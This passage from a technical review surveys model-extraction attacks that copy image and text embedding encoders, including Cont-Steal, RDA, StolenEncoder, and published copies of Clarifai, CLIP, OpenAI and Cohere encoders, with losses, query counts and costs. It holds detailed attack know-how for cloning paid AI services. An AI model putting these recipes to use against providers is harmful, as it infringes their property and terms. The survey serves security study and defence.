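Sha and colleagues argue that plain matching wastes information because it handles each image by itself. Their attack, Cont-Steal, trains the surrogate on how each image relates to all the others in its batch. For every image i it creates two altered versions and sends one to the victim, which returns vᵢ, and the other to the surrogate, which returns sᵢ. The loss for a batch of N images is the average over i of:

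$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, v_k)/\tau) + \sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, s_k)/\tau)}$$

The numerator grows as sᵢ, the surrogate's embedding of image i, becomes more similar to the victim's embedding of that image. The first sum in the denominator, which InfoNCE also uses, pushes sᵢ away from the victim's embeddings of other images. Cont-Steal adds the second sum, which pushes sᵢ away from the surrogate's embeddings of other images. This nearly doubles the number of comparisons without requiring more queries.

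Sha and colleagues compared the losses on a CIFAR10 victim, with CIFAR10 classification as the downstream task. The columns show which images the attacker sent.

| Attack | CIFAR10 images | STL10 images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain matching (MSE) | 79.0% | 50.0% |
| StolenEncoder | 80.8% | 76.7% |
| InfoNCE | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Cont-Steal | 85.4% | 82.8% |

Plain matching worked fairly well with images from the victim's own training distribution but very poorly without them, while the contrastive attacks lost about three points. Without those images, Cont-Steal beat plain matching by 32.8 points and InfoNCE beat it by 29.7, so Cont-Steal's extra comparisons account for about three points of its gain.

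One of their experiments seems to contradict this. Sha and colleagues write that removing the second sum lowered agreement from 0.817 to 0.314, but their results table labels the missing term as the first sum. The table is probably right, since a loss without the second sum is essentially InfoNCE, which did nearly as well as the full loss in the comparison above.

Cont-Steal's weakness is that it needs many queries, because it sends the victim a new altered version of every image in every epoch. Sha and colleagues put the cost of copying a SimCLR encoder at $11.83, against $58.68 for training it from scratch, but their figure includes only $10 for queries, or 10,000 queries at $1 per thousand. If the attacker has 10,000 images and trains for 100 epochs, the algorithm as they describe it sends a million queries. That would cost $1,000 at their price and $120 at Google's current price, which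 is still about twice the cost of training this small encoder from scratch.

### Averaging several answers

In *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried to match Cont-Steal's accuracy with fewer queries. They also doubted StolenEncoder's central assumption that a victim returns similar embeddings for different versions of an image, because the victim may not have learned to do this for the kind of images the attacker uses. When they embedded 500 altered versions of each of five images, some embeddings were closer to another image's group than to their own, so the embedding of a single version can be a misleading training target.

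The RDA attack makes ten altered versions of each image, queries the victim once with each, and stores the average of the ten embeddings, called a prototype. The attacker sends no more queries after that. In every epoch, the surrogate embeds five new versions of each image, and the loss pulls all five towards the image's prototype and pushes them away from the prototypes of other images. Another term in the loss compares the surrogate's embedding with the prototype in both length and direction. It uses logarithms so that the pull towards the prototype doesn't weaken as the match improves. For example, raising the squared error from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.29 to this term, compared with 0.12 for a rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

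Wu and colleagues ran the four attacks against one CIFAR10 victim, using the same 2,500 images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives the copy's accuracy as a percentage of the victim's. The last column averages this over their seven downstream tasks.

| Attack | Queries | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Traffic signs | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | 2,500 | 63.4 | 45.4 | 20.3 | 64.0 |
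| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.0 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 82.1 |
| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | 80.4 | 73.9 | 95.6 | 88.5 |
| RDA, one query per image | 2,500 | 83.8 | 77.5 | 94.3 | 89.8 |
| RDA, ten queries per image | 25,000 | 85.9 | 83.1 | 101.6 | 93.7 |

With one query per image, RDA has nothing to average, so its lead over StolenEncoder in that row must come from its loss and from training on five versions of each image. Averaging ten answers per image added another four points but took ten times as many queries.

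Averaging several queries of the same image seems to help mainly attackers who are short of images, and few are, since they can download unlabeled photographs by the million. When Wu and colleagues fixed the budget at 2,500 queries, RDA's copy reached 76.4% on CIFAR10 with 2,500 different images, 71.4% with 1,250 images queried twice each, and 65.4% with 500 images queried five times each. They also showed that RDA with 2,500 images and ten queries each beat StolenEncoder with 25,000 different images, by 78.5% to 76.2%, but they give no score for RDA itself with 25,000 different images.

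Their results are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. StolenEncoder kept 98% of the victim's accuracy on traffic signs in Liu and colleagues' test but 64% in Wu and colleagues' test, though both victims were small ResNets trained on CIFAR10 with SimCLR and both attackers had 2,500 images. One likely reason is the classifier on top. Liu and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers, which can use information that a single linear layer can't, while Wu and colleagues used linear evaluation. The victims also scored higher on the same signs with the larger classifier, at 80.7% compared with 61.8%.

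The studies also differ on which distance works best. In Liu and colleagues' tests, straight-line distance gave a copy that scored 79.4% on traffic signs, and cosine distance gave 61.1%. Wu and colleagues found the reverse, averaging 72.5% over seven tasks with cosine similarity and 61.0% with MSE. Their complete loss reached 73.3%, less than a point above cosine similarity alone. KL divergence, the usual loss for copying a classifier's probabilities, scored 20.3% on CIFAR10 for Sha and colleagues and 77.4% for Wu and colleagues. A loss may do best in one paper only because it suits that paper's learning rate, targets and classifier, and small gaps between losses probably mean little.

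All the copies did worse on downstream tasks that needed fine distinctions. On a set of 200 bird species, RDA's copy kept 57% of the victim's accuracy, Cont-Steal's 55% and StolenEncoder's 45%. On handwritten digits, a task so easy that good and poor copies score about the same, the copies from all four attacks kept at least 96%.

The more recent *BESA* (2025) targets encoders that their providers defend. It assumes the attacker can make only a limited number of queries and has images that may or may not resemble the victim's training data. The paper's full title describes its approach as "perturbation recovery", which means trying to undo the changes a defense has made to the embeddings.

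### Unfamiliar images and an unknown architecture

In tests by Liu and colleagues, copies performed about equally well whether or not the queries resembled the victim's training data. Copies of an encoder trained on CIFAR10 scored 78.8% on traffic signs when the queries came from the victim's training data, 78.8% when they were new images of the same kind, and 79.4% when they came from ImageNet. However, ImageNet differs from CIFAR10 mainly in being broader, since it covers a thousand kinds of object.

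Narrow collections did worse. Wu and colleagues gave RDA 2,500 images from each of several sources and measured the copy on three tasks:

| Source of the queries | CIFAR10 | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 81.3% | 59.3% | 75.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.4% | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| Traffic signs | 68.5% | 54.8% | 73.7% |
| House numbers | 63.6% | 42.0% | 68.8% |

An attacker who cared only about traffic signs would still have done better to query with Tiny ImageNet than with traffic signs, and the same holds for house numbers. Varied images reveal more of what the victim encoder has learned, including the parts that a narrow task later relies on.

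Not knowing the victim's architecture matters little if the attacker chooses a capable network for the copy. Cont-Steal copied a ResNet-18 into five different architectures, and the copies' accuracy on CIFAR10 ranged from 81.1% for MobileNetV2, a small network built for phones, to 84.2% for a ResNet-34. It got 83.9% when the architectures matched. Liu and colleagues copied seven different victims into a ResNet-34, and the copies matched or beat nearly all of them, but some of the victims were poor. A VGG19, an older design, scored 26.9% on traffic signs and its copy scored 41.7%. The attacker would have done better on that task with its own SimCLR encoder, which scored 71.4% after training on the same 2,500 images without any queries.

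### Transformer victims

Most of the victims so far are ResNets and other convolutional networks, which process an image through small neighborhoods of pixels. Many newer encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across all of them. Sha and colleagues attacked two vision transformers that were available online. They call one ViT, and the other is a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image. They report the copies' agreement with the victims on CIFAR10 classification.

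| Query images | ViT, plain matching | ViT, Cont-Steal | MAE, plain matching | MAE, Cont-Steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.745 | 0.967 | 0.555 | 0.712 |
| STL10 | 0.553 | 0.942 | 0.451 | 0.624 |
| House numbers | 0.587 | 0.944 | 0.419 | 0.548 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.602 | 0.696 | 0.395 | 0.501 |

The ViT copy closely matched its victim. The victim's classifier was wrong on 10.4% of the images, and the copy disagreed with it on only 3.3%, so the copy must have made the same mistake as the victim on at least 7%. House numbers worked almost as well as CIFAR10 images here, unlike in Wu and colleagues' attack. The number of queries may explain the difference, because Cont-Steal sends new versions of its images in every epoch, whereas Wu and colleagues' attacker had only 2,500 images. Gray pictures of clothing worked poorly for copying both victims.

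The MAE victim scored about as well as the ViT on CIFAR10 (90.0%) but was much harder to copy, possibly because an MAE learns to fill in missing patches and isn't trained to give two versions of an image similar embeddings. Cont-Steal trains the surrogate to match the victim's embedding of one version when given another, and that embedding is a worse target if the victim embeds the two versions differently. StolenEncoder also assumes that the victim embeds them similarly, so it might have the same problem.

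These results come from one ten-class task, and there is little other evidence on transformers. Liu et al. and Wu et al. both attacked a ResNet version of OpenAI's CLIP. In 2023, Wu et al. described attacks designed for much larger transformer encoders as largely unexplored.

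## Has this worked on commercial image encoders and on CLIP?

Researchers have copied one commercial image encoder and CLIP's image encoder well enough that the copies nearly match the originals on simple classification tasks. Nobody appears to have published an attack on a live service that embeds both images and text.

### Three encoders from outside the laboratory

Liu and colleagues attacked encoders they had trained themselves and three built by other organizations. Two of the three were free to download: Google's ResNet-50, trained with SimCLR on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, and the image encoder of an OpenAI CLIP model, a modified ResNet-50. The third was General Embedding, a paid service from Clarifai, which didn't disclose the encoder's architecture, training data or input size.

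They used StolenEncoder, which queries the victim once per image. They sent 64,058 images to Google's encoder, 113,000 to CLIP and 5,000 to Clarifai, all from STL10. Each copy was a ResNet-34. For every encoder, they trained a classifier with two hidden layers on each of four tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), grayscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives accuracy in percent. The first two rows come from their earlier experiment on a small encoder trained on CIFAR10.

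| Encoder | Queries | Digits | Clothing | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR10 encoder | | 97.9 | 89.4 | 59.6 | 80.7 |
| Its copy | 2,500 | 98.0 | 90.3 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| Google ImageNet encoder | | 98.2 | 91.5 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Its copy | 64,058 | 98.7 | 89.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| CLIP image encoder | | 98.7 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 80.5 |
| Its copy | 113,000 | 96.6 | 84.8 | 71.3 | 74.5 |
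| Clarifai General Embedding | | 97.4 | 89.6 | 67.2 | 61.0 |
| Its copy | 5,000 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 68.4 | 58.2 |

Every copy kept at least 93% of its victim's accuracy on every task.

### What $16 bought from Clarifai

Clarifai charged $3.20 per thousand images, so the 5,000 queries cost $16. Training the copy took about six minutes on one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues compared this with the $931.60 they paid to train and test the four classifiers through the service.

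The larger figure, $931.61, is what Clarifai would charge a customer to embed all 291,128 images in the four datasets once. What Clarifai spent on building its encoder is unknown. An attacker sends 5,000 images, trains the copy, and embeds the other images without paying Clarifai. Accuracy with the copy was 2.8 points lower than with the service on traffic signs and 1.4 points lower on clothing, but slightly higher on house numbers.

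The saving grows with the size of the job, since the theft costs the same for ten thousand images as for ten million, and it shrinks when prices fall. At Google's current rate for images, the same 5,000 queries would cost $0.60 and the full bill would be about $35.

It is unclear how much of the copy's accuracy came from Clarifai. In the CIFAR10 experiment, the encoder the attacker trained without sending any queries reached 71.4% on traffic signs, ten points better than Clarifai's own encoder. Liu and colleagues don't report this baseline for the three outside encoders, so a reader can't tell how much the copy learned from the service and how much any network would learn from 5,000 photographs.

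### What the CLIP copy saved

Copying CLIP's image encoder took 113,000 images and 53.9 hours on one Quadro RTX 6000. Liu and colleagues report that training the original took 400 million image–text pairs and 432 hours on 592 V100 processors (255,744 processor-hours). The attacker used less than 0.03% as many images.

The comparison overstates the saving. The 432 hours are the 18 days it took to train the largest ResNet in the CLIP family, but Liu and colleagues copied a ResNet-50, which is much smaller. CLIP's training also produced a text encoder, which the attack did not copy. Even allowing for these differences, copying took far less computation than training. If the ResNet-50 had needed only 1% of the largest ResNet's computation, that would be about 2,560 processor-hours, or 47 times what the copy took.

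The 93% figure also overstates the copy's quality. The classifier built on CLIP got 9.6% of the clothing pictures wrong, while the one built on the copy got 15.3% wrong, over 50% more errors. On traffic signs, the error rate rose from 19.5% to 25.5%. Of the three outside encoders, CLIP was the hardest to copy, even though it received the most queries.

### Why the four tasks are a weak test

On traffic signs, the small encoder trained on 50,000 CIFAR10 images scored as well as CLIP and almost 20 points better than Clarifai. Its copy, made with 2,500 queries, beat the copy of CLIP on all four tasks. The comparison is rough, because Liu and colleagues used 32×32 images with the small encoder and enlarged them for the others. The tasks are also a poor measure of an image encoder, because recognizing digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs takes little of the broad visual knowledge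 that CLIP got from its 400 million image-text pairs. A copy can therefore do well on them without having acquired much of that knowledge.

Copies lose more accuracy on harder tasks, as Dziedzic and colleagues' copies of an ImageNet encoder did on CIFAR100. Wu and colleagues compared their RDA attack with StolenEncoder and Cont-Steal on Food101, which has 101 kinds of dish. The StolenEncoder copy kept only 40% of the victim's accuracy, while the other two kept just under 80%. Wu and colleagues don't say which encoder they attacked in that test, so the result may not carry over to CLIP.

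Two other groups have copied CLIP's image encoder. Sha and colleagues measured how well each copy agreed with the original on CIFAR10 classification:

| Query images | Plain matching | Cont-Steal |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 81.5% | 88.9% |
| STL10 | 55.0% | 90.5% |
| House numbers | 57.8% | 89.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 46.5% | 59.8% |

Agreement of about 90% is good but less impressive than it sounds, because any two classifiers as accurate as the one built on CLIP (90.3%) must agree on at least 80.6% of the images, even if neither is a copy of the other.

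Wu and colleagues' attack on CLIP took 600,000 queries, ten for each of 60,000 images. That would cost $72 at Google's current price and $1,920 at the price Clarifai charged. They describe the copy's performance as comparable to CLIP's, but their tests were again small classification tasks, such as recognizing digits and traffic signs.

A copy that agrees closely with its victim may still not be a safe replacement. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) examined attacks on classifiers for tabular data, medical images and text. The attacker's queries were consistent with a family of copies that matched the victim about equally well overall but differed from one another in their predictions. An encoder's longer outputs should narrow that family, though the paper didn't test encoders.

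### What it would take to copy both towers

CLIP's two encoders, often called towers, are useful mainly because they let a user compare a picture directly with a sentence. Assigning each picture to the nearest class description is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labeled examples or classifier training. Image search does the reverse, finding the pictures nearest to a sentence.

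None of the tests above measures this, because each of them trains a new classifier on the copy's embeddings. That training hides any difference between the copy's coordinates and the victim's, whereas zero-shot classification doesn't train a classifier. Suppose the toy encoder from the first section also embeds pictures, and places a photograph of the sleeping cat at (6, 3, 2). The photograph's cosine similarity is 0.95 to the cat sentence, (2, 2, 1), 0.76 to the kitten sentence, (1, 2, 2), and 0.19 to the central bank sentence, so the user gets the right description.

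Suppose an attacker's image tower matches the victim's except that it swaps the first and third numbers, so it places the photograph at (2, 3, 6). As with the sign-reversed surrogate in the first section, a classifier trained on its embeddings would do as well as one trained on the victim's. But the photograph now has a similarity of 0.76 to the cat sentence and 0.95 to the kitten sentence, so the user gets the wrong answer. The copy would work again if the text tower made the same swap.

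Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarking Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Multi-modal Embedding as a Service*, tested a large CLIP model with an existing watermarking method that alters only text embeddings. The model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.4% to 62.6%. In a test of matching captions to photographs, the share of searches with a correct result in the top five fell from 91.1% to 47.9%. They then multiplied both the image and text embeddings by the same matrix instead. Every score stayed within 0.2 points of the original, because the matrix is very close to a rotation and so largely preserves the positions of the image and text embeddings relative to each other, which CLIP depends on.

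An attacker who wants the full abilities of CLIP therefore has more to do than Liu and colleagues did:

1. Send text as well as images. The captions have to be as varied as the searches that users will type, just as the images have to be varied.
2. Train a text tower as well as an image tower.
3. Keep both in one set of coordinates. The simplest way is to match each tower closely to the victim's embeddings, since the victim's towers are already aligned. The images and captions then don't even need to come in pairs. With true pairs, the attacker can also train the copy to reproduce the victim's similarity between each picture and each caption.

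The third requirement affects the choice of loss, because contrastive losses can push images farther apart than the victim does. Wu and colleagues noticed that CLIP's image embeddings are bunched more unevenly than those of Google's encoder, which they attributed to text sharing the space. Pushing images apart would have spread the copy's embeddings too evenly, so when they attacked CLIP, they gave the loss term that matches embeddings 20 times the weight of the term that separates images. They weighted the two equally in their other attacks.

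An attacker who needs only zero-shot classification with a fixed list of classes can save money by copying just the image encoder, paying the service once to embed the class descriptions, and storing the results. A thousand classes would take a thousand short text queries. The copied encoder must still be faithful to the original, and this approach doesn't help with search, where every new phrase needs a text embedding.

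### The one attack on both towers

Tang and colleagues also ran an extraction attack on OpenAI's CLIP. They queried it with the 3 million image–caption pairs in the public Conceptual Captions dataset, then trained a copy with mean squared error. They were testing whether their watermark would show up in the copy, so they didn't report the copy's accuracy on zero-shot classification or search.

They did report a sign that the copy was faithful. Their watermark rotates all the embeddings a customer receives. After they undid this rotation, the copy's embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with CLIP's own. However, a high average can hide poor matching, as the translation experiment by Jha and colleagues showed.

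The attacker also had a large advantage because the copy started as OpenCLIP, a public re-creation of CLIP that can already classify and search images by text. Tang and colleagues give no scores for OpenCLIP before the attack, so we can't tell from their experiment what the 3 million queries added. An attacker could reasonably start this way, but this is different from training a ResNet-34 from random weights, as Liu and colleagues did.

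### Multimodal services on sale

An attack on both towers would threaten services such as Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Cohere's Embed Multimodal v4. The published experiments have not tested such an attack on a live service. Clarifai's service was live, but the attackers copied only image embeddings. CLIP has both towers, but anyone can download it.

Legal risk, not the price of queries, is probably why nobody has published an attack. Embedding 3 million images with Google's service would cost $360, and 3 million captions of 30 tokens each would add $18. Wu and colleagues write that they avoided commercial APIs because unauthorized use might break the law. Instead, they simulated a service with public models from OpenMMLab and Hugging Face, and assumed that the attacker knew only the length of the embeddings. Their copies reached 85% and almost 100% of the victims' accuracy on CIFAR10,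 and 108% and 91% on CIFAR100. Liu and colleagues did attack a paid service, and notified Clarifai that its encoder was vulnerable.

A modern service may also be harder to copy than CLIP. Cohere's encoder can take text and images together as one input and return a single embedding. A copy would have to learn how the encoder combines the two, and an attacker who sent only separate images and captions would see no examples of this.

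## Can commercial text-embedding services be copied, and at what cost?

In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) spent less than $300 per model to copy commercial encoders from OpenAI and Cohere. When searching web passages, the copy of Cohere's encoder did as well as the original, and the copy of OpenAI's did nearly as well. On search tasks in other fields, both copies scored about a tenth lower than the originals.

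### A head start from public networks

Liu and colleagues trained their image surrogates from random weights, but an attacker who copies a text model usually starts from a publicly available network, such as BERT, that has already learned a lot about language. If the provider started from a similar network, the attacker only has to copy what the provider's further training added.

Krishna et al. (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied the models behind services that answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. With a few hundred dollars of queries, they made copies only slightly worse than the originals, even when the queries were random strings of words. Their attack assumed that attacker and victim both started from a large pretrained model.

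*Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend* (Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues, 2023) shows that a sentence encoder can also be copied, with up to 40 times fewer queries than the original had training examples. At that ratio, copying an encoder trained on a million sentences would take 25,000 queries.

Later papers disagree about how much this attacker knew. Tamber and colleagues write that the attacker fully knew the victim's architecture and training data and could therefore choose similar ones. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes a weaker attacker, who sees the embeddings and may also know the architecture family and the pretraining datasets. This attacker downloads a pretrained network with the same architecture, or at least the same output length, and trains it on any public text.

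The victim models were also easier targets than a commercial service. Tamber and colleagues list them as TinyBERT, BERT base and RoBERTa large (a relative of BERT), each fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The tests came from SentEval, a collection of sentence tasks that predates BERT, and did not cover search, a main use of commercial encoders.

### How the copies of OpenAI's and Cohere's encoders were made

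Tamber and colleagues attacked the best encoders that OpenAI and Cohere then sold. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large accepts up to 8,192 tokens and returns 3,072 numbers, while Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 accepts up to 512 tokens and returns 1,024 numbers. Cohere also asks customers to label each input as a search question, a document, or a text for classification or clustering, and embeds it accordingly. OpenAI doesn't use such labels. The two models scored almost the same on MTEB's search tasks, with 55.4 for OpenAI's and 55.0 for Cohere's.

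The attack had four steps:

1. Collect text. MSMARCO is a public collection of 8.8 million web passages and 809,000 questions that people typed into the Bing search engine. Tamber and colleagues removed near-duplicate passages and set aside 500,000 texts for checking progress, which left 8.7 million for training.
2. Embed every text with the victim encoder once and store the results.
3. Build the surrogate from BERT base (110 million weights) or BERT large (340 million). The surrogate averages the outputs of BERT's last layer into one vector of 768 or 1,024 numbers, and a linear layer converts that vector to the victim's length. Each text starts with "Query: " or "Document: ", so that one network can imitate both of Cohere's search modes.
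4. Train the surrogate to point its embeddings in the same direction as the victim's.

For a batch of n texts, with t for the victim's embedding and s for the surrogate's, the loss in the last step is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{t_i \cdot s_i}{\lVert t_i \rVert \, \lVert s_i \rVert}$$

This is the negative of the average cosine similarity, so a perfect copy scores −1. If the victim's embedding of the cat sentence is (2, 2, 1) and the surrogate's is (2, 1, 2), that sentence contributes −0.89 to the average.

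Both services return embeddings of length 1, and the surrogate scales its own to the same length. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 × (their cosine similarity), so raising the similarity always lowers the distance. The loss is therefore equivalent to the direct matching used in the vision attacks.

### The bill

Training cost more than the queries. BERT large took 268 hours to train on one RTX 6000 Ada GPU, which Tamber and colleagues priced at the going rental rate of $0.74 an hour.

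| | Copy of OpenAI's encoder | Copy of Cohere's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings for all the texts | $88 | $68 |
| Training BERT large, 268 hours | $198 | $198 |
| Total with BERT large | $286 | $266 |
| Total with BERT base (104 hours) | $165 | $145 |

At OpenAI's price of $0.13 per million tokens, $88 pays for about 680 million tokens, or about 73 per text. OpenAI still charges that price. At the lowest paid tier's limit of a million tokens a minute, collecting the embeddings would take about 11 hours. Training BERT large took 40 passes through the data, all using the stored embeddings.

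The bill covers one successful run per copy. It leaves out taxes, the researchers' time and any trial runs, such as those in which higher learning rates made training unstable. But Cohere had published embeddings of the MSMARCO passages, so an attacker could have avoided most of the $68.

### How well the copies search

Tamber and colleagues tested the copies on two kinds of search. The TREC Deep Learning tests use MSMARCO passages, the same kind of text the copies had trained on. The other 17 datasets come from BEIR and cover fields such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. The copy embedded the questions, the documents or both, and the API embedded the rest. The table gives nDCG@10 for the BERT large copies.

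| Test | Victim | API alone | Copy embeds questions | Copy embeds documents | Copy embeds both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages (TREC) | Cohere | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.6 | 71.8 |
| Web passages (TREC) | OpenAI | 71.7 | 69.1 | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| Other fields (BEIR) | Cohere | 52.8 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| Other fields (BEIR) | OpenAI | 52.5 | 47.4 | 49.7 | 46.7 |

The last column matters most to someone starting a rival service, who would have no access to the original. On BEIR, the Cohere copy scored 5.7 points below the original and the OpenAI copy scored 5.8 points below. The smaller BERT base copies scored 45.9 and 43.5.

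The losses behind these averages vary widely by dataset. The Cohere copy lost 18 points on FEVER, a fact-checking set (89.0 to 70.7), and 11 on Natural Questions (61.6 to 50.7). The OpenAI copy lost 15 points on questions about finance (54.7 to 40.0) but less than one on finding duplicate Quora questions (88.9 to 88.0). A buyer of the rival service might notice no difference or find it much worse, depending on the subject.

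The experiment has no baseline for BERT trained on MSMARCO in the ordinary way, without either API. Earlier encoders trained on MSMARCO did poorly in other fields, which suggests that the victims' embeddings helped. But an attacker who just wanted good search could have used a free encoder built on BERT base, which had already scored 55.1 on MTEB's search tasks, level with both services.

### Searching the provider's own embeddings

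The Cohere copy scored highest on BEIR when it embedded only the queries and Cohere's API embedded the documents. Its score was 51.9, within a point of the API's own.

Tamber and colleagues attribute the advantage of using the surrogate to embed only one side to errors that add up when it embeds both. Suppose embeddings are directions on a circle, with a question at 0°, the right document at 30° and a wrong one at −42°. The right document is closer to the question. If the surrogate either puts the question at −5° or moves both documents by +5°, the gaps become 35° and 37°, and the right document is still closer. If it makes both errors, the gaps become 40° and 32°, and the wrong document ranks first. Errors can also cancel, so the ranking would stay correct if the surrogate moved everything by +5°.

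This doesn't explain why the Cohere copy was so much better with questions than with documents. One likely reason is that a search compares one question with thousands or millions of documents. If the copy misplaces each document differently, some irrelevant ones will probably land close to the question. Misplacing the question is a single error, which shifts the scores of similar documents in similar ways.

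That reasoning should apply to any service, yet the OpenAI copy did better with documents (49.7) than with questions (47.4). Only about 8% of the training texts were questions. The OpenAI copy may have needed more, but Tamber and colleagues didn't test this.

A copy that embeds only questions suits a customer who has already paid to embed a large document collection. The customer can run searches on their own computer, which is faster and keeps users' questions away from the provider. It saves little money, because a million questions of 30 tokens cost about $3 at Cohere's price, and the $266 copy would pay for itself only after nearly 90 million of them. The customer still needs the provider to embed new documents.

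Engineers now use this arrangement openly to make search cheaper, with a large encoder for documents and a small one for questions:

- *LEAF* (2025) trains the small encoder directly in the large one's embedding space and does not need the large one's weights.
- *HARNESS-LM* (2026), a method for search advertising, trained a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen encoder to match the question embeddings of a 4-billion-weight one. The small encoder recovered the large one's search quality on documents that the large one had embedded. Both belong to the same Qwen family, so the result may not hold for unrelated encoders.
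- *NanoVDR* (2026) copied the question side of an encoder that embeds images of document pages. The copy has 70 million weights against the original's 2 billion. It processes only text, but it can search the original's image embeddings because questions and pages share one space.

The last result suggests an easier way to copy part of a multimodal service. A customer who has already stored embeddings of their images might need to copy only the text encoder, and could do so without sending the service any more images.

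### More text from the same source

Copies trained on small amounts of data did well on web passages. Tamber and colleagues trained BERT base on random subsets of the data and measured its average nDCG@10 on the two TREC tests, using the copy to embed both questions and documents. The costs in the last column are estimates from their prices and training times.

| Embeddings used | Copy of Cohere | Copy of OpenAI | Approximate cost of one copy |
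|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 67.5 | 59.4 | $5 |
| 400,000 | 69.8 | 64.9 | $18–19 |
| 8.7 million | 71.4 | 68.6 | $145–165 |
| API alone | 71.1 | 71.7 | |

More data helped less outside MSMARCO. On four BEIR datasets (COVID-19 research, nutrition, scientific papers and scientific claims), the Cohere copy averaged 44.5 with 100,000 embeddings and 47.4 with 8.7 million, while the API averaged 53.1. Using 87 times as much data closed only about a third of the gap. Tamber and colleagues suggest trying more varied text next, which is consistent with the vision results, where broad image collections made better queries than narrow ones.

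### Why the contrastive loss lost

Contrastive losses usually beat plain matching in the vision attacks, as Sha and colleagues found with Cont-Steal. Tamber and colleagues got the opposite result when they tried Cont-Steal's loss on the Cohere encoder with 100,000 embeddings. Averaged over six datasets, the copy trained with the cosine loss scored 52.1, while the contrastive copies scored 21.2 at a temperature of 0.01 and 47.1 at 0.05.

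The comparison is unfair to the contrastive loss. Sha and colleagues don't report their temperature, so Tamber and colleagues tried two values common in training search encoders. The score was 26 points higher at 0.05 than at the lower value. They didn't test anything above 0.05, so the best temperature could well be higher.

A very low temperature in the contrastive loss can stop a copy from improving. Suppose a surrogate's embedding has a similarity of 0.8 to its target and at most 0.7 to any other embedding in the batch. At a temperature of 0.01, each of the others contributes at most exp(−10) times as much to the loss as the target does. A batch of 256 texts has 510 others, so the loss is at most about 0.02. It then does almost nothing to raise the similarity above 0.8, although a mismatch that large could easily change the order of search results. The cosine loss still pulls the embedding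 towards its target.

Tamber and colleagues suggest a different reason, that pushing texts apart may do harm when many are similar. The text attack also started from a pretrained network and had far more data than most of the vision attacks, so the surrogate had less need for the extra comparisons. Recent work on compressing encoders supports plain matching for text. *NanoVDR* uses only a cosine loss, and *HARNESS-LM* uses straight-line distance.

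### Copying two services at once

Tamber and colleagues also joined each text's two embeddings end to end into a vector of 4,096 numbers and trained one BERT large surrogate on these vectors. The similarity of two joined embeddings is the average of the two services' similarities, so the combined search can correct some of each service's mistakes. The queries cost $156, which brings the total to about $354.

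| nDCG@10, average of six datasets | API | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 59.1 | 56.7 |
| OpenAI | 60.2 | 55.0 |
| Both joined | 62.6 | 57.7 |

The joined copy beat the better single copy by one point. Its average score is lower than either API's, although Tamber and colleagues write that it "often scores stronger than either API model alone". It beat both APIs on one of the six datasets and one of them on three others. On COVID-19 research it scored 70.0, while the copy of Cohere alone scored 73.5.

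The surrogates also worked without their final linear layer. With BERT base, the 768-dimensional embeddings that enter this layer scored 55.3 for the Cohere copy and 53.8 for the OpenAI copy, compared with 55.4 and 53.3 for the full-length outputs. These shorter embeddings take a quarter of the storage of OpenAI's originals, which is an advantage for a rival service. However, they can't be used to search the victim's stored documents, because they are no longer in the victim's embedding space.

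### Does it help to hide the starting network?

A copy of Cohere's encoder trained on 100,000 embeddings did better on web passages than a copy of OpenAI's trained on 400,000. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's encoder, like their copies, started from a version of BERT. Cohere published its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the code identifies it as BERT's. The encoder's 512-token limit and 1,024 outputs also match BERT large. OpenAI's encoder accepts much longer texts, which makes BERT an unlikely starting point.

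They advise providers to start from a network (the "backbone") that attackers can't easily guess, to keep details such as the tokenizer private, and to remember that published embeddings are free training data for a copy.

The evidence for the first recommendation is thin because there were only two victims, and they differed in more than their backbones. OpenAI's embeddings are three times as long as Cohere's, and a surrogate that ends in a linear layer on 1,024 numbers can vary them in at most 1,024 independent directions, which could explain some of the gap. Tamber and colleagues never tried to copy OpenAI's encoder from another backbone, which would have been a more direct test. On BEIR, the two BERT large copies fell equally far short of their victims when they embedded everything, so a matching backbone seems to have made the Cohere copy more faithful without making it a better replacement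 in unfamiliar fields.

Sharing a backbone should still help the attacker. If a provider trained only a linear layer on top of an unchanged public network, an attacker who guessed the network could recover the whole encoder. They would compute the network's outputs and solve for the layer, as in the earlier example of a linear model. That would take roughly as many queries as the network has output dimensions, perhaps a thousand.

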